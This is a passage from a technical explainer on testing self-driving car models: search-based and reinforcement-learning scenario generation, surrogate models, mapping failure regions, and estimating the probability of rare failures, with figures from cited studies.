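Real searches are much larger. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) represents each road as 50 curvature values. In each generation, it applies crossover with probability 0.8 and mutation with probability 0.2, and sometimes swaps two sections of the same road. It keeps the 3,000 roads with the best fitness, then selects 2,000 for diversity to keep the roads from becoming too similar. After 50 generations, the vehicle's mean probability of leaving the lane was 33%.

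The study also found that roads with high fitness had segments that weren't smooth. Road E has the same flaw. Where its curvature jumps from −6 to 12, the front wheels of a car with a 3-metre wheelbase would have to turn by about 3 degrees instantly. Real roads spread such a change over a transition curve, so the failure on E may be due to the road's unrealistic shape. Limiting the change in curvature between neighbouring stretches would exclude this road.

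Finding failures does not prove that the search helped. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) evolved roads made of smooth Bezier curves and found at least one failing road in every trial. But random roads might do the same if the lane-keeping system is weak.

### Near-failures as a guide

A driving model with a continuous output helps the search because passing runs can be ranked by how close they came to failure. If the simulator had reported only "pass" for roads A to D, the program would have had no basis for choosing B and D over A and C.

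The grid in the low-sun example from the first section has 1,800 tests, of which 36 fail, so random testing needs 50 tests on average to find the first failure. A search guided by the cross-track error needs roughly 20. Another 100 tests pass with an error above the floor of 0.2 metres, so the search needs about 13 random tests to find an error above the floor. It then moves to a neighbouring cell whenever the error there is larger, and reaches a failure after about six more tests.

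The other 1,664 tests, 92% of the grid, all have an error of 0.2 metres, so they can't guide the search. If the model drove perfectly until the glare hid the lane markings and then immediately left the road, every test outside the failure region would have the same error, and the search would be no better than random testing.

A fitness function can also give varying scores but measure the wrong thing. One of the functions in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) multiplies the car's distance from the lane centre by the angle between the car and the lane. A car that drives parallel to the lane with two wheels over the line therefore scores zero, the same as a centred car. The method also measures the car's distances to the oncoming lane and to the edge of the road, which would reveal the problem if the line borders either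 one.

### Several objectives

A car can fail in several ways, and a single score that adds them up may conceal how close the car came to each kind of failure. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, keeps the scores separate. One test dominates another if it brings the car at least as close to every kind of failure and closer to at least one. Suppose that in test P the car comes within 0.1 metres of the lane edge and 3 metres of another vehicle, in test Q the distances are 0.5 and 0.5 metres, and in test R they are 0.5 and 3 metres. P and Q both dominate R, but neither dominates the other, so NSGA-II ranks both above R. Among tests that don't dominate one another, it ranks a test higher when fewer others have similar scores.

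A search can also use objectives other than different hazards. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) describes an earlier method, DeepJanus, that uses NSGA-II to find pairs of similar scenarios, one that the car passes and one that it fails, so that a point on the failure boundary lies between them.

When there are six or more requirements, tests that trade one off against another are of little use, because the tester wants at least one clear violation of each. Many-objective methods for software testing therefore search for violations of each requirement separately, store the best test for each, and focus on the requirements that no test has yet violated.

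Search can also use the consistency rules described earlier. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) evolve two populations, one of scenarios and one of changes to them, such as added fog. Fitness measures how far a change breaks a consistency rule, such as that the steering should stay the same. This can reveal unsafe behaviour before it leads to a collision. Experts who assessed the violations found in one driving system judged that most were real safety risks.

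### Changing the scene during the drive

A genetic algorithm of this kind scores a drive only after it has ended, so it can't react to what the car is doing. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent can react during the drive. It takes one action at a time, receives a reward after each, and learns which actions lead to a high total reward. In testing, the agent controls the surroundings while the driving model controls the car.

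Ul Haq, Shin and Briand's MORLOT tests TransFuser, a driving system that plans waypoints from a camera image and laser measurements, in the CARLA simulator. At each step, a reinforcement learning agent makes one small change, such as moving the sun by 2.5 degrees, thickening the fog, or pressing the lead vehicle's accelerator slightly harder. The agent tries to make TransFuser violate six requirements, including staying in lane, reaching the destination in time, and not hitting other vehicles or pedestrians. For most of them, the reward is 1 divided by the remaining distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 when the violation occurs.

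MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the total future reward expected from each action in each situation. It keeps a separate table for each requirement. At each step, it chooses an action using the table for the requirement that had the highest reward on the previous step, among those not yet violated. Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT was significantly more effective than random search and existing many-objective methods.

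Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and traced MORLOT's advantage over random search to the way the software detected collisions. With the default setting, random search ran without the simulator's collision sensors and relied on calculated distances, which often stopped just short of zero in a real collision. MORLOT had the sensors. These are the average numbers of violations per four-hour run, over 20 runs on each road:

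| Road | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random search did as well as MORLOT. Giamattei and colleagues found two main reasons why MORLOT hardly learned. It described each situation by 19 nearly continuous numbers, so the same situation almost never occurred twice and its table entries were of no use later. It also spent much of its time aiming for collisions with traffic signs and other fixed objects. The reward for this was high because such objects were often close, but no run produced such a collision.

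They then gave the agent one goal, a collision with the lead vehicle, and replaced the table with a neural network that can generalise between similar situations. On the straight road and the right turn, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random search. On the left turn it caused fewer than random search, although it brought the two vehicles closer together over time. The reward for closeness led it to steer the lead vehicle in a way that rarely ended in a collision, so the fitness improved without the search getting nearer to a failure.

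Many of the collisions were also alike. In the most common type, the lead vehicle hit an obstacle and stopped with its tail in the lane, and TransFuser didn't avoid it. Many violations can therefore come from a single weakness.

### Changing images or changing scenarios

A search can also alter the camera images directly. A program with access to the network can calculate how much a slight change in each pixel value would change the steering angle, then shift every value in the harmful direction. If changing any one of the 70,851 values in a PilotNet image by a single brightness level moved the steering angle by 0.0001 degrees, changing all of them in the harmful direction would move it by about 7 degrees, assuming the effects add up. Changing each value up or down at random, as camera noise might, would typically move the angle by less than 0.03 degrees because most of the effects cancel.

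Such an image shows that the network is sensitive, but a car may never encounter it. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 papers on testing to 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker. One of the methods, UniAda, finds a single pattern of pixel changes that misleads both steering and acceleration across several video frames. The practitioners doubted that a real camera would capture anything like the altered images. They were more interested in a method that places a misleading pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians.

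Changes to scenario parameters are more useful than pixel changes for mapping a failure region, for the reasons given in the first section. A pattern of pixel changes helps only if someone can identify a physical cause for it.

### Surrogate models

Simulation is slow. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand found that a drive in CARLA took five minutes on average, so simulating 2,000 roads in each of 50 generations would take nearly a year. A surrogate model uses earlier drives to predict the outcomes of new ones, so the tester simulates only the most promising candidates. Most surrogates predict a pass, failure or severity directly from the scenario parameters. SAMOTA, an earlier method for driving systems, does this with standard curve fitting.

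*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how the whole drive would unfold. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. The world model learns from the log of an agent's reinforcement learning, which records the observations, actions and outcome of each attempt. Given an untested road, DreamTest sets up a starting state, then repeatedly predicts the agent's next action and the state that follows, without running the simulator or the agent.

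At each step t, the model estimates the probability d_t that the drive ends there, and a failure score y_t between 0 and 1 in case it does. The score of one predicted drive is

$$s=\sum_t d_t\,y_t\prod_{u<t}(1-d_u),$$

so each failure prediction counts in proportion to the probability that the drive lasts until that step and then ends. If d is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 over three steps and y is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the score is 0.425. DreamTest averages the scores of several predicted drives on the same road, because its predictions include random variation.

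Xu and colleagues tested it in three environments. In Parking, an agent steers a car into a space. In Humanoid, it keeps a simulated body upright. In DonkeyCar, it drives from camera images along a track defined by 24 numbers, and fails if it leaves the road. Each method proposed 50 tests, which the researchers then ran in the real simulator. They counted only novel failures, meaning failures whose parameters didn't match a failure already in the training log. The figures are averages over ten runs, using ten surrogates of the same type together:

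| Environment | Best search with DreamTest | Best search with another surrogate | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% | 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | 0.005 |

The Humanoid gain could easily be due to chance. The DonkeyCar result matters most here because that agent steers from images, and a further test supports the explanation for it. When the researchers kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from the road, without simulating the drive, a measure of how well it ranks failures above passes fell from 0.393 to 0.177. The predicted drives don't have to be accurate in detail because they are only used to choose which roads to simulate first.

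The comparison with random testing is less convincing because the random roads were apparently easier than the logged ones. Random tests found fewer than one novel failure in 50 on DonkeyCar, but the fully trained agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads that the researchers reran, or about six in 50.

DreamTest also needs a log of the tested agent's own attempts. A model that learned by imitating human drivers, as PilotNet did, has no such log, so its developers would first have to let it drive many times in a simulator.

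### An accurate surrogate that trapped the search

DreamTest found 12.2 novel failures per run on DonkeyCar by drawing 3,000 new roads, ranking them by a surrogate model's scores and simulating the top 50. A genetic algorithm using the same surrogate produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the training log, leaving only 3.8 novel ones. These were also less varied, covering 1.1 groups of similar failures per run against 4.8 with ranking.

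The genetic algorithm started from roads with recorded failures and mutated them. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest correctly identified a dense failure region around one of these roads, so the search stayed there. Less accurate surrogates may have done better because errors in their scores let the search move elsewhere. The best of them found 6.7 novel failures with the same genetic algorithm.

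A better surrogate doesn't guarantee a better search. The road search from 2024 excludes near-duplicates from reproduction, but it could still fill its 50 tests with slightly different versions of one crash. Ranking new roads avoids this. A full run on DonkeyCar took less than half an hour, compared with 30 to 40 hours for hill climbing, which improves one road step by step.

### Keeping invalid tests out

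An agent that controls another vehicle and is rewarded for any collision may learn to cut in directly in front of the tested car or ram it from behind. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every collision against rules based on ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety tests. A collision is invalid if the other vehicle cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. The agent gains 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one, in proportion to how far the gap fell short of the safe distance.

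For a tested car at speed v_f behind a vehicle at speed v_l, the safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a}+v_f\tau+d_{\min},$$

where a is the maximum braking of both vehicles (5 m/s²), τ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and d_min is 5 metres. If both travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, the first term is zero and the safe distance is 10 metres. If the vehicle in front is travelling at only 20 metres per second, the safe distance is 32.5 metres.

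This is a lenient test of validity. At 90 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in 0.4 seconds, and the two-second rule for human drivers would require 50 metres. The reaction time comes from a market-research article that puts automated systems at around 0.1 seconds. A system that needs half a second to react would need 17.5 metres, so it could not avoid some of the collisions that count as its failures.

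Dynasto, by Humeniuk and colleagues, searches in two steps. A reinforcement-learning agent first learns to cause valid collisions. A genetic algorithm then replays the agent's recorded actions from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, while the tested car reacts anew in each run. With the same number of runs (4,000), the two steps together found 60–70% more valid failures than the agent alone. An earlier agent that was rewarded for any collision, valid or not, found fewer valid ones than a simple genetic algorithm. The experiments used a two-dimensional simulator with only two vehicles, and the tested controllers received exact positions and speeds. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on a model that steers from images.

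### What practitioners think

Song and colleagues reviewed 17 papers, 16 of which concerned ways to generate critical scenarios. The practitioners considered most of these relevant, but not MORLOT. They found its scenarios hard to interpret and thought that a search aimed only at violating requirements might produce unrealistic scenarios, so it would need further constraints. They had similar doubts about MOEQT, another reinforcement-learning method. A sequence of dozens of small changes to fog, sunlight and traffic is harder to explain than a fixed setting such as "dense fog, 80-metre bend".

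The practitioners preferred CCTest, which calculates the hardest situations that a car could still handle, given its braking and acceleration. This deals with validity before the test instead of afterwards. They also found EpiTESTER highly useful. It is a genetic algorithm that temporarily fixes the less important parameters so that the search can concentrate on the influential ones, and they thought it could help identify critical and rare scenarios as the company's scenario database grows. They were concerned about the published methods in general because even simple scenarios have many parameters, and they couldn't tell how the methods deal with this.

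Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that its software couldn't easily modify, and methods with several stages would be hard to fit into its existing tools. These other obstacles had little to do with the quality of the search. This evidence comes from one company's first reactions to summaries of papers, and nobody tried the methods on its system.

The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. *Drivora* (2026) provides part of one, with a shared scenario format and a single interface for 12 driving systems, but leaves a broad comparison of testing techniques to future work. Demand is likely to grow, since participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, expect tools to select tests and identify problems with less manual work.

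### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing shows that none of the tests it ran met the failure criterion. Failures may still exist, and the studies above contain several examples of searches that missed them:

- The detector may not register them. Without collision sensors, random search in Giamattei and colleagues' experiment recorded no collisions with the lead vehicle on any road. With the sensors on, it averaged 9.2 per run on the left turn alone.
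- The search method may be unsuitable. In Parking, a genetic algorithm with one of the older surrogates found no novel failures in any of its ten runs, while DreamTest with hill climbing averaged 14.5.
- The fitness may lead elsewhere, as the reward for closeness did on the left turn.

The parameter domain may also leave out the dangerous condition, or the failure region may be too small to find within the test budget. If a region fills 0.1% of the domain, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. No such figure is available for a guided search, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. For the same reason, the share of its tests that fail doesn't measure how often the car will fail in use. The genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar produced failures in 74% of its tests by returning to roads where the agent was known to fail. Estimating the failure rate in use requires a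 different kind of sampling.

If a search finds no failures, a team can learn more from that result by running the same search on a model with a known weakness, such as an earlier version that left its lane in low sun. If the search finds that failure within the same budget, it can at least detect failures of that kind and size. The team should also run random tests with the same detector and budget. If the random tests find failures that the guided search missed, the fitness function or the search method is probably at fault.

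## How is a list of failures turned into a described region?

A tester turns a list of failures into a described region by adding tests that pass, fitting a boundary between the passes and the failures, and checking that boundary on fresh tests. Automated searches look for the worst failures, which often lie close together, so they don't describe the region by themselves. On an automated parking system, 89 failures found at random covered the failure region better than 429 found by a genetic algorithm. A short rule such as "low sun on a tight bend" is usually the most useful description. A tester needs few tests to measure how often the model fails where the rule applies, but many more to measure how many failures lie outside it.

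### Why the worst tests don't outline a region

In the low-sun example from the first section, the failure region is a triangle of 36 grid cells. A search for the largest cross-track error ends in one corner of the triangle, where the sun is at 1 degree, the radius is 25 metres and the car strays by 1.75 metres. We can't tell from this result where the failures stop.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that searching with several scores doesn't cover the whole failure region. NSGA-II and similar algorithms move towards the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on one score without doing worse on another. With two scores, the failures fill an area on a plot of one score against the other, but the front is only a curve along the edge of that area. The paper likewise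 argues that if the failures fill an n-dimensional region of the parameter space, the tests on the front fill at most n − 1 dimensions.

The argument about parameters has exceptions. Suppose each test has two parameters, making it a point on a plane, and three scores measure its distance from three fixed points. Inside the triangle those points form, moving closer to one always means moving away from another, so every test in the triangle is on the Pareto front. The argument usually holds when there are fewer scores than parameters. It also applies only to the tests a search ends with, and the search runs many others on the way.

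Sorokin and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. A pedestrian crossed in front of a self-parking car, and three parameters varied: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and when the pedestrian set off. They first simulated a grid of 25 values per parameter, or 15,625 tests, which took about 43 hours. They then gave each search method 2,000 tests and measured how well the failures it found (A) covered the failures on the grid (Z):

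$$\mathrm{CID}(A,Z)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\min_{x\in A}\lVert z-x\rVert .$$

This is the average distance from a grid failure to the nearest failure the method found, so lower is better. Finding a hundred near-copies of one failure hardly lowers it. Under the loosest of their three failure criteria, 3.6% of the grid counted as failures, and under the strictest, 0.4% did. The distances below are averages over ten runs, and the counts are from one run.

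| Method | Distance, loose criterion | Distance, strict criterion | Failures found, loose | Failures found, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.073 | 0.272 | 89 | 10 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.438 | 429 | 111 |
| NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.313 | 137 | 69 |
| OMOPSO (particle swarm) | 0.106 | 0.451 | 57 | 5 |

The counts include every failure found during the run, not just those on the final front. The diversity version rewards tests that differ from earlier ones and replaces some of the weakest tests with random ones. It covered the region better than plain NSGA-II, but not better than random testing. Under the strict criterion, random testing's lead over both versions of NSGA-II could be due to chance. On a second system, a network that classifies handwritten digits, random testing covered the failures best under all three criteria.

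Random testing did well partly because the failures weren't very rare. Running 2,000 random tests produces about 70 failures in a region that fills 3.6% of the domain, but usually none in one that fills 0.01%. For a region that small, a guided search is better for finding a first failure, and random tests around that failure can then show how far the region extends.

Pareto search is also the better choice when the goal is to find the Pareto front itself. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that reduce a system's performance as much as possible while changing its input as little as possible. In one test, it scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly a search recovers the whole front, compared with 0.510 for random search.

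### Learning the boundary during the search

A search can also use the tests that pass. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024) combines NSGA-II with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

1. NSGA-II runs for several generations.
2. The program labels every test so far as a pass or a failure.
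3. It trains the support vector machine on the parameters and labels.
4. It draws 30 random tests from the area where the classifier predicts failure, and simulates them.
5. The best tests so far start the next round of NSGA-II.

An earlier method used decision trees, which split one parameter at a time and so describe a region as a set of boxes. Those boxes may have untested corners. A support vector machine can learn a curved boundary. On a parking system with three parameters, the new method found 93 distinct failures on average, compared with 69 for the decision-tree method and 28 for random search.

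However, Sorokin and Kerscher counted two failures as distinct if their scores differed enough. Two tests with almost the same parameters can therefore count as distinct, so the 93 failures may still cover little of the region. A program can use the learned boundary to check a given set of conditions, but the boundary is hard to put into words because it is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on past tests.

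### Testing every combination

A full grid shows the whole region, at the resolution its spacing allows. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) uses one to test a learned controller on a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The controller outputs a schedule of steering, pedal and gear commands. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of 180 and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

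They chose most of the test parameters by asking how the manoeuvre could fail. For example, the tyres may reach the limit of their grip, which shows up as high sideways acceleration. This is more likely on a slippery road, so they included weather. The car may also fail to rotate fully, so they varied the speed at which it starts to turn, the heading at which it begins to counter-steer, and the wait before the manoeuvre. To check the test itself, they added two parameters that shouldn't matter, including day or night. Acceptance was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night.

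The six parameters gave 1,152 combinations, of which the team accepted 195, or 16.9%. When the car started to turn at 10 metres per second, it helped to counter-steer later. At 6 metres per second, only combinations with the earliest counter-steering worked. Varying one parameter at a time would have missed this interaction.

The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% in its original conditions, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost the whole drop to the new test conditions. But the grid varies the turning speed and the counter-steering angle, which the controller itself sets, so much of the grid tests a modified controller. The best pair of settings had an acceptance rate of 56%. A quarter of that pair's trials started half a second after the simulator placed the car, and every trial with that start time failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension.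 Without those trials, the pair's acceptance rate rises to 75%.

A grid can also suggest the wrong cause. Only 4.9% of trials in fog succeeded, but the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when those trials began. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the fog and the rolling start, so the rule "fails in fog" would be premature.

To reduce the number of trials, they replayed the results with an adaptive search. It starts at the corners of the grid, looks for the boundary between neighbouring successes and failures, tries some points in the middle, and then tests the neighbours of every success. It needed 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes. The 14 it missed were in two small groups surrounded by failures.

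### Working outwards from one failure

Boundary search starts from a known failure and moves away until a test passes. Suppose the known failure in the low-sun example is at 4 degrees and 100 metres. A test at 200 metres passes, so the boundary lies between 100 and 200 metres. Halving the interval twice gives a pass at 150 metres and a failure at 125, so the boundary must lie between those two distances (the true value is 137.5). Ten halvings would locate a boundary within a 1,000-metre range to within a metre.

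Huang and colleagues repeat this in many directions and join the outermost failures into a shape. They assume there is only one failure region and that it is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the failures come from two regions, the joined shape also includes the passing tests between them.

In simulations, results got worse as the region became thinner and the number of parameters grew. For regions 100 times longer than they were wide, searching in fixed directions recovered anything from the whole region to less than a tenth of it, depending on how the region was rotated. Spreading out the directions made rotation matter much less. The experiments used artificial shapes and small numerical programs, so they don't show how often the failure regions of driving models are convex.

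DeepJanus, the search from the previous section, finds pairs of similar tests in which one passes and the other fails. It also rewards pairs that differ from those already found, which spreads them along the boundary between passing and failing. A pair is useful to a developer because the difference between its two tests is small enough to examine. But even a hundred pairs don't show which points of the boundary belong to the same region, or whether every test on the failing side fails.

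NASA's SYSAI framework fits a statistical model to the tests so far and uses it to place new tests near the estimated boundary. It then describes the boundary with simple geometric shapes, which a few numbers can specify. NASA researchers applied it to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline.

### Maps and clusters

DeepHyperion produces a map with readable features as its axes. For a driving model, these could be the sharpness of a bend and the height of the sun. The search is designed to fill as many cells of the map as possible, so the map also shows which combinations nobody has tested. The map can exaggerate a region, because a cell may contain one failure among hundreds of possible tests that pass. Running more random tests within a marked cell would show what share fail. Sorokin and colleagues also point out that the number of filled cells doesn't measure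 what share of all failures the search found.

Clustering sorts a list of failures into kinds. Dynasto, the method by Humeniuk and colleagues for finding valid collisions with another vehicle, reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns for each of two driving systems. It turns each simulation into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, brakes again, collision". The distance between two sequences is the number of events that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Dynasto then links each failure to the failures most similar to it and looks for densely linked groups.

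This distance can be larger between two collisions with the same cause than between two with different causes. The program records an event at every time step, so a cut-in with five steps of braking is three edits away from a cut-in with two. Replacing the cut-in with "no event" takes only one edit but changes the cause of the collision. The group tuned the clustering on about 100 scenarios that they had sorted by hand, which probably reduces such mistakes.

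To turn a cluster of failures into a region, a tester also needs to know which similar tests pass. The same is true of clusters in recorded data. Clustering is still a useful first step if the failures have several causes, because a tester can then fit a separate rule to each cluster.

### A rule from ten tests

The following invented example uses the low-sun model again. The tester has ten results:

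| Sun height | Curve radius | Largest cross-track error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 50 m | 1.55 m | Fail |
| 1° | 125 m | 1.35 m | Fail |
| 3° | 100 m | 1.25 m | Fail |
| 5° | 75 m | 1.15 m | Fail |
| 4° | 125 m | 1.05 m | Fail |
| 8° | 50 m | 0.95 m | Pass |
| 3° | 175 m | 0.95 m | Pass |
| 2° | 225 m | 0.85 m | Pass |
| 4° | 200 m | 0.75 m | Pass |
| 10° | 100 m | 0.55 m | Pass |

A decision tree first looks for the single limit that best separates failures from passes. This is a radius of 150 metres, halfway between the 125 metres of the widest failing curve and the 175 metres of the next test. Two passes remain below that limit, at sun heights of 8 and 10 degrees. The highest sun among the failures is 5 degrees, so the second limit is halfway between 5 and 8. The rule is:

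*The model fails if the radius is at most 150 metres and the sun is at most 6.5 degrees high.*

The rule classifies all ten tests correctly, but this is weak evidence because the rule's limits were fitted to those same tests. Fresh tests can measure the rule's precision (the share of tests inside the rule that fail) and its coverage (the share of all failures that lie inside the rule).

To measure precision, the tester draws 60 random tests inside the rule, and 50 of them fail, so the precision is 83%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 91%.

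Coverage also requires tests outside the rule. The rule fills 1.6% of the full range, which runs from 1 to 45 degrees and from 25 to 1,000 metres. Suppose 3 of 1,000 random tests in the other 98.4% fail. The estimated coverage is then

$$\frac{0.833\times1.6\%}{0.833\times1.6\%+0.003\times98.4\%}\approx82\%.$$

With only three failures, the true failure rate outside the rule could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.87%. This puts coverage between about 61% and 96%, even if we ignore the smaller uncertainty about precision. Coverage is less certain after 1,000 tests than precision is after 60.

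Testing close to the rule finds more failures per test. With the sun up to 10 degrees and radii up to 250 metres, about one in ten tests outside the rule fails, compared with about one in 330 over the whole range outside it. But tests near the rule would miss a separate failure region elsewhere, so the tester also needs some tests across the rest of the range.

The ten passing tests inside the rule's region would also show how to improve the rule. They all lie towards the corner where the sun is near 6.5 degrees and the radius is near 150 metres, because the true boundary slopes. A decision tree can only approximate a slope with a staircase of boxes, but the condition "sun height plus radius divided by 25 is less than 9.5" matches the true boundary exactly. If the tester changes the rule after looking at these tests, the new rule needs another fresh set of tests.

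Both percentages assume tests spread evenly over the parameter range, not over the conditions that the car will meet on the road.

### Several regions and many parameters

A rule can have high precision and still miss an entire region. In Sorokin and colleagues' example with two separate failure regions, finding many failures in one region and none in the other gives an average distance of 0.237, worse than the 0.163 for finding a handful in each. But a tester can calculate this distance only if a grid or some other even sample has already revealed both regions.

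Such samples soon take too long as parameters are added. The parking grid took 43 hours with three parameters, so a grid with a fourth parameter of 25 values would take about 45 days. Boxes also become misleading. A box that spans 90% of the range of each of 32 parameters contains only 3.4% of the possible combinations, although it seems to include nearly all of them. A rule for so many parameters is practical only if a few of them cause most of the failures.

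### When the same test can pass and fail

If a simulator moves pedestrians at random or the model samples its path, a single run may put a test on the wrong side of the boundary. If two neighbouring tests each fail half the time, running each once gives one pass and one failure half the time. This looks like a boundary even though the tests are equally dangerous. One misleading result can send a boundary search into the wrong half of the interval.

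Repeating each test is a simple remedy, but 10 failures in 20 runs are still consistent with a failure probability anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is often better to run many different tests in the area, fit a failure probability that changes smoothly with the parameters, and draw the boundary where that probability crosses the chosen level.

*Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) presents MLCSHE, a method that also defines the boundary by probability. It looks for the hazard boundary of a learned component inside a larger system, the point at which the component's behaviour makes the whole system unsafe. Some mistakes are harmless, as when a car mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian and still stops. The same mistake can also be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, a steering error of 0.5 degrees is within the earlier tolerance at 30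 km/h but exceeds it at 50 km/h.

MLCSHE searches for combinations of a scenario and a component behaviour. It splits this large search into smaller ones that evolve together. In a case study of an autonomous vehicle, it found the boundary more effectively and efficiently than an ordinary genetic algorithm.

Because the search varies the component's behaviour directly, developers could reuse the resulting boundary after retraining the network, as long as the rest of the system stays the same. They would still need to test which of the dangerous behaviours the network produces and in which conditions.

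### Covering situations is not the same as finding faults

Some testers report situation coverage, the share of listed situations that their tests include. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), Hawkins and Alexander of the University of York planted faults in the software of a simulated car to test whether situation coverage helped find them. Tests chosen for situation coverage performed only very slightly better than random tests. The software was simple, so the result may not apply to a complex driving system.

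The J-turn study shows that a search can get a perfect coverage score and still miss results. Its adaptive search missed 14 of the 195 successes but scored 100% on an index that counts how many of the chosen values of each parameter appear in at least one trial. No parameter had more than four values, so four well-chosen trials could have reached the same score. The search had tested 92.8% of the boundary, and this second measure did reflect the missing successes, but the team could calculate it only because they had already run the full grid.

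## How is the probability of rare failures estimated?

Testers estimate the probability of a rare failure by simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur on the road, then weighting each failure to correct for this. In favourable cases, this cuts the number of simulated drives from millions to thousands. The result depends on how common the tester assumes each condition to be. If the tests miss a failure region altogether, the estimate is too low and its margin of error can still look small.

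### Three different tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Falsification means finding any failure, as most of the automated searches described earlier do. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure whose conditions are most probable. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system will fail when conditions occur as they do in its intended use.

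In the low-sun example from the first section, any of the 36 failing cells completes the first task. If gentler bends and a higher sun are more common than sharp bends and a very low sun, the most likely failure is a mild one at the edge of the region, perhaps the one at 4 degrees and 125 metres, where the car strays by 1.05 metres. The answer to the third task is about 0.1% of driving. It can't be worked out from the first two answers, because a single failure doesn't show how large its region is or whether there are other regions.

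### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability P is to draw n sets of conditions at random, as often as they occur in use, simulate a drive in each, and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. The standard error of the estimate, relative to P itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}} .$$

Estimating a failure probability P with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however small P is. The expected number of failures in n independent drives is nP, so if P is one in a million, that means about 100 million drives. At five minutes each, the average in Ul Haq, Shin and Briand's CARLA experiments, these drives would take one computer about 950 years.

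A tester who sees no failures can still calculate an upper bound. The probability of n drives without a failure is (1 − P)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for P gives

$$P=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is the 95% upper bound. A thousand drives without a failure therefore rule out, at this confidence level, only failure probabilities above about 0.3%. Showing that P is below one in a million takes 3 million drives with no failures.

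### The same argument in road miles

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to test driving on public roads. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

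That is the easiest case, and even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion, or roughly 500 years for the same 100 cars. Less serious events require far less driving. A fleet would need only 1.6 million crash-free miles, about a month's driving, to show that its crash rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

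In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with the conclusion but points out that the argument assumes the system and its use don't change. A developer who retrains the driving model halfway through the 275 million miles can't simply add the miles driven before and after retraining.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the test conditions from a different distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the real distribution p. Each failure then counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

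$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i),$$

where I(x) is 1 if the drive fails and 0 if it passes. A condition that q produces 100 times too often has a weight of 1/100, so on average the estimate is correct. This holds only if q can produce every failure that p can.

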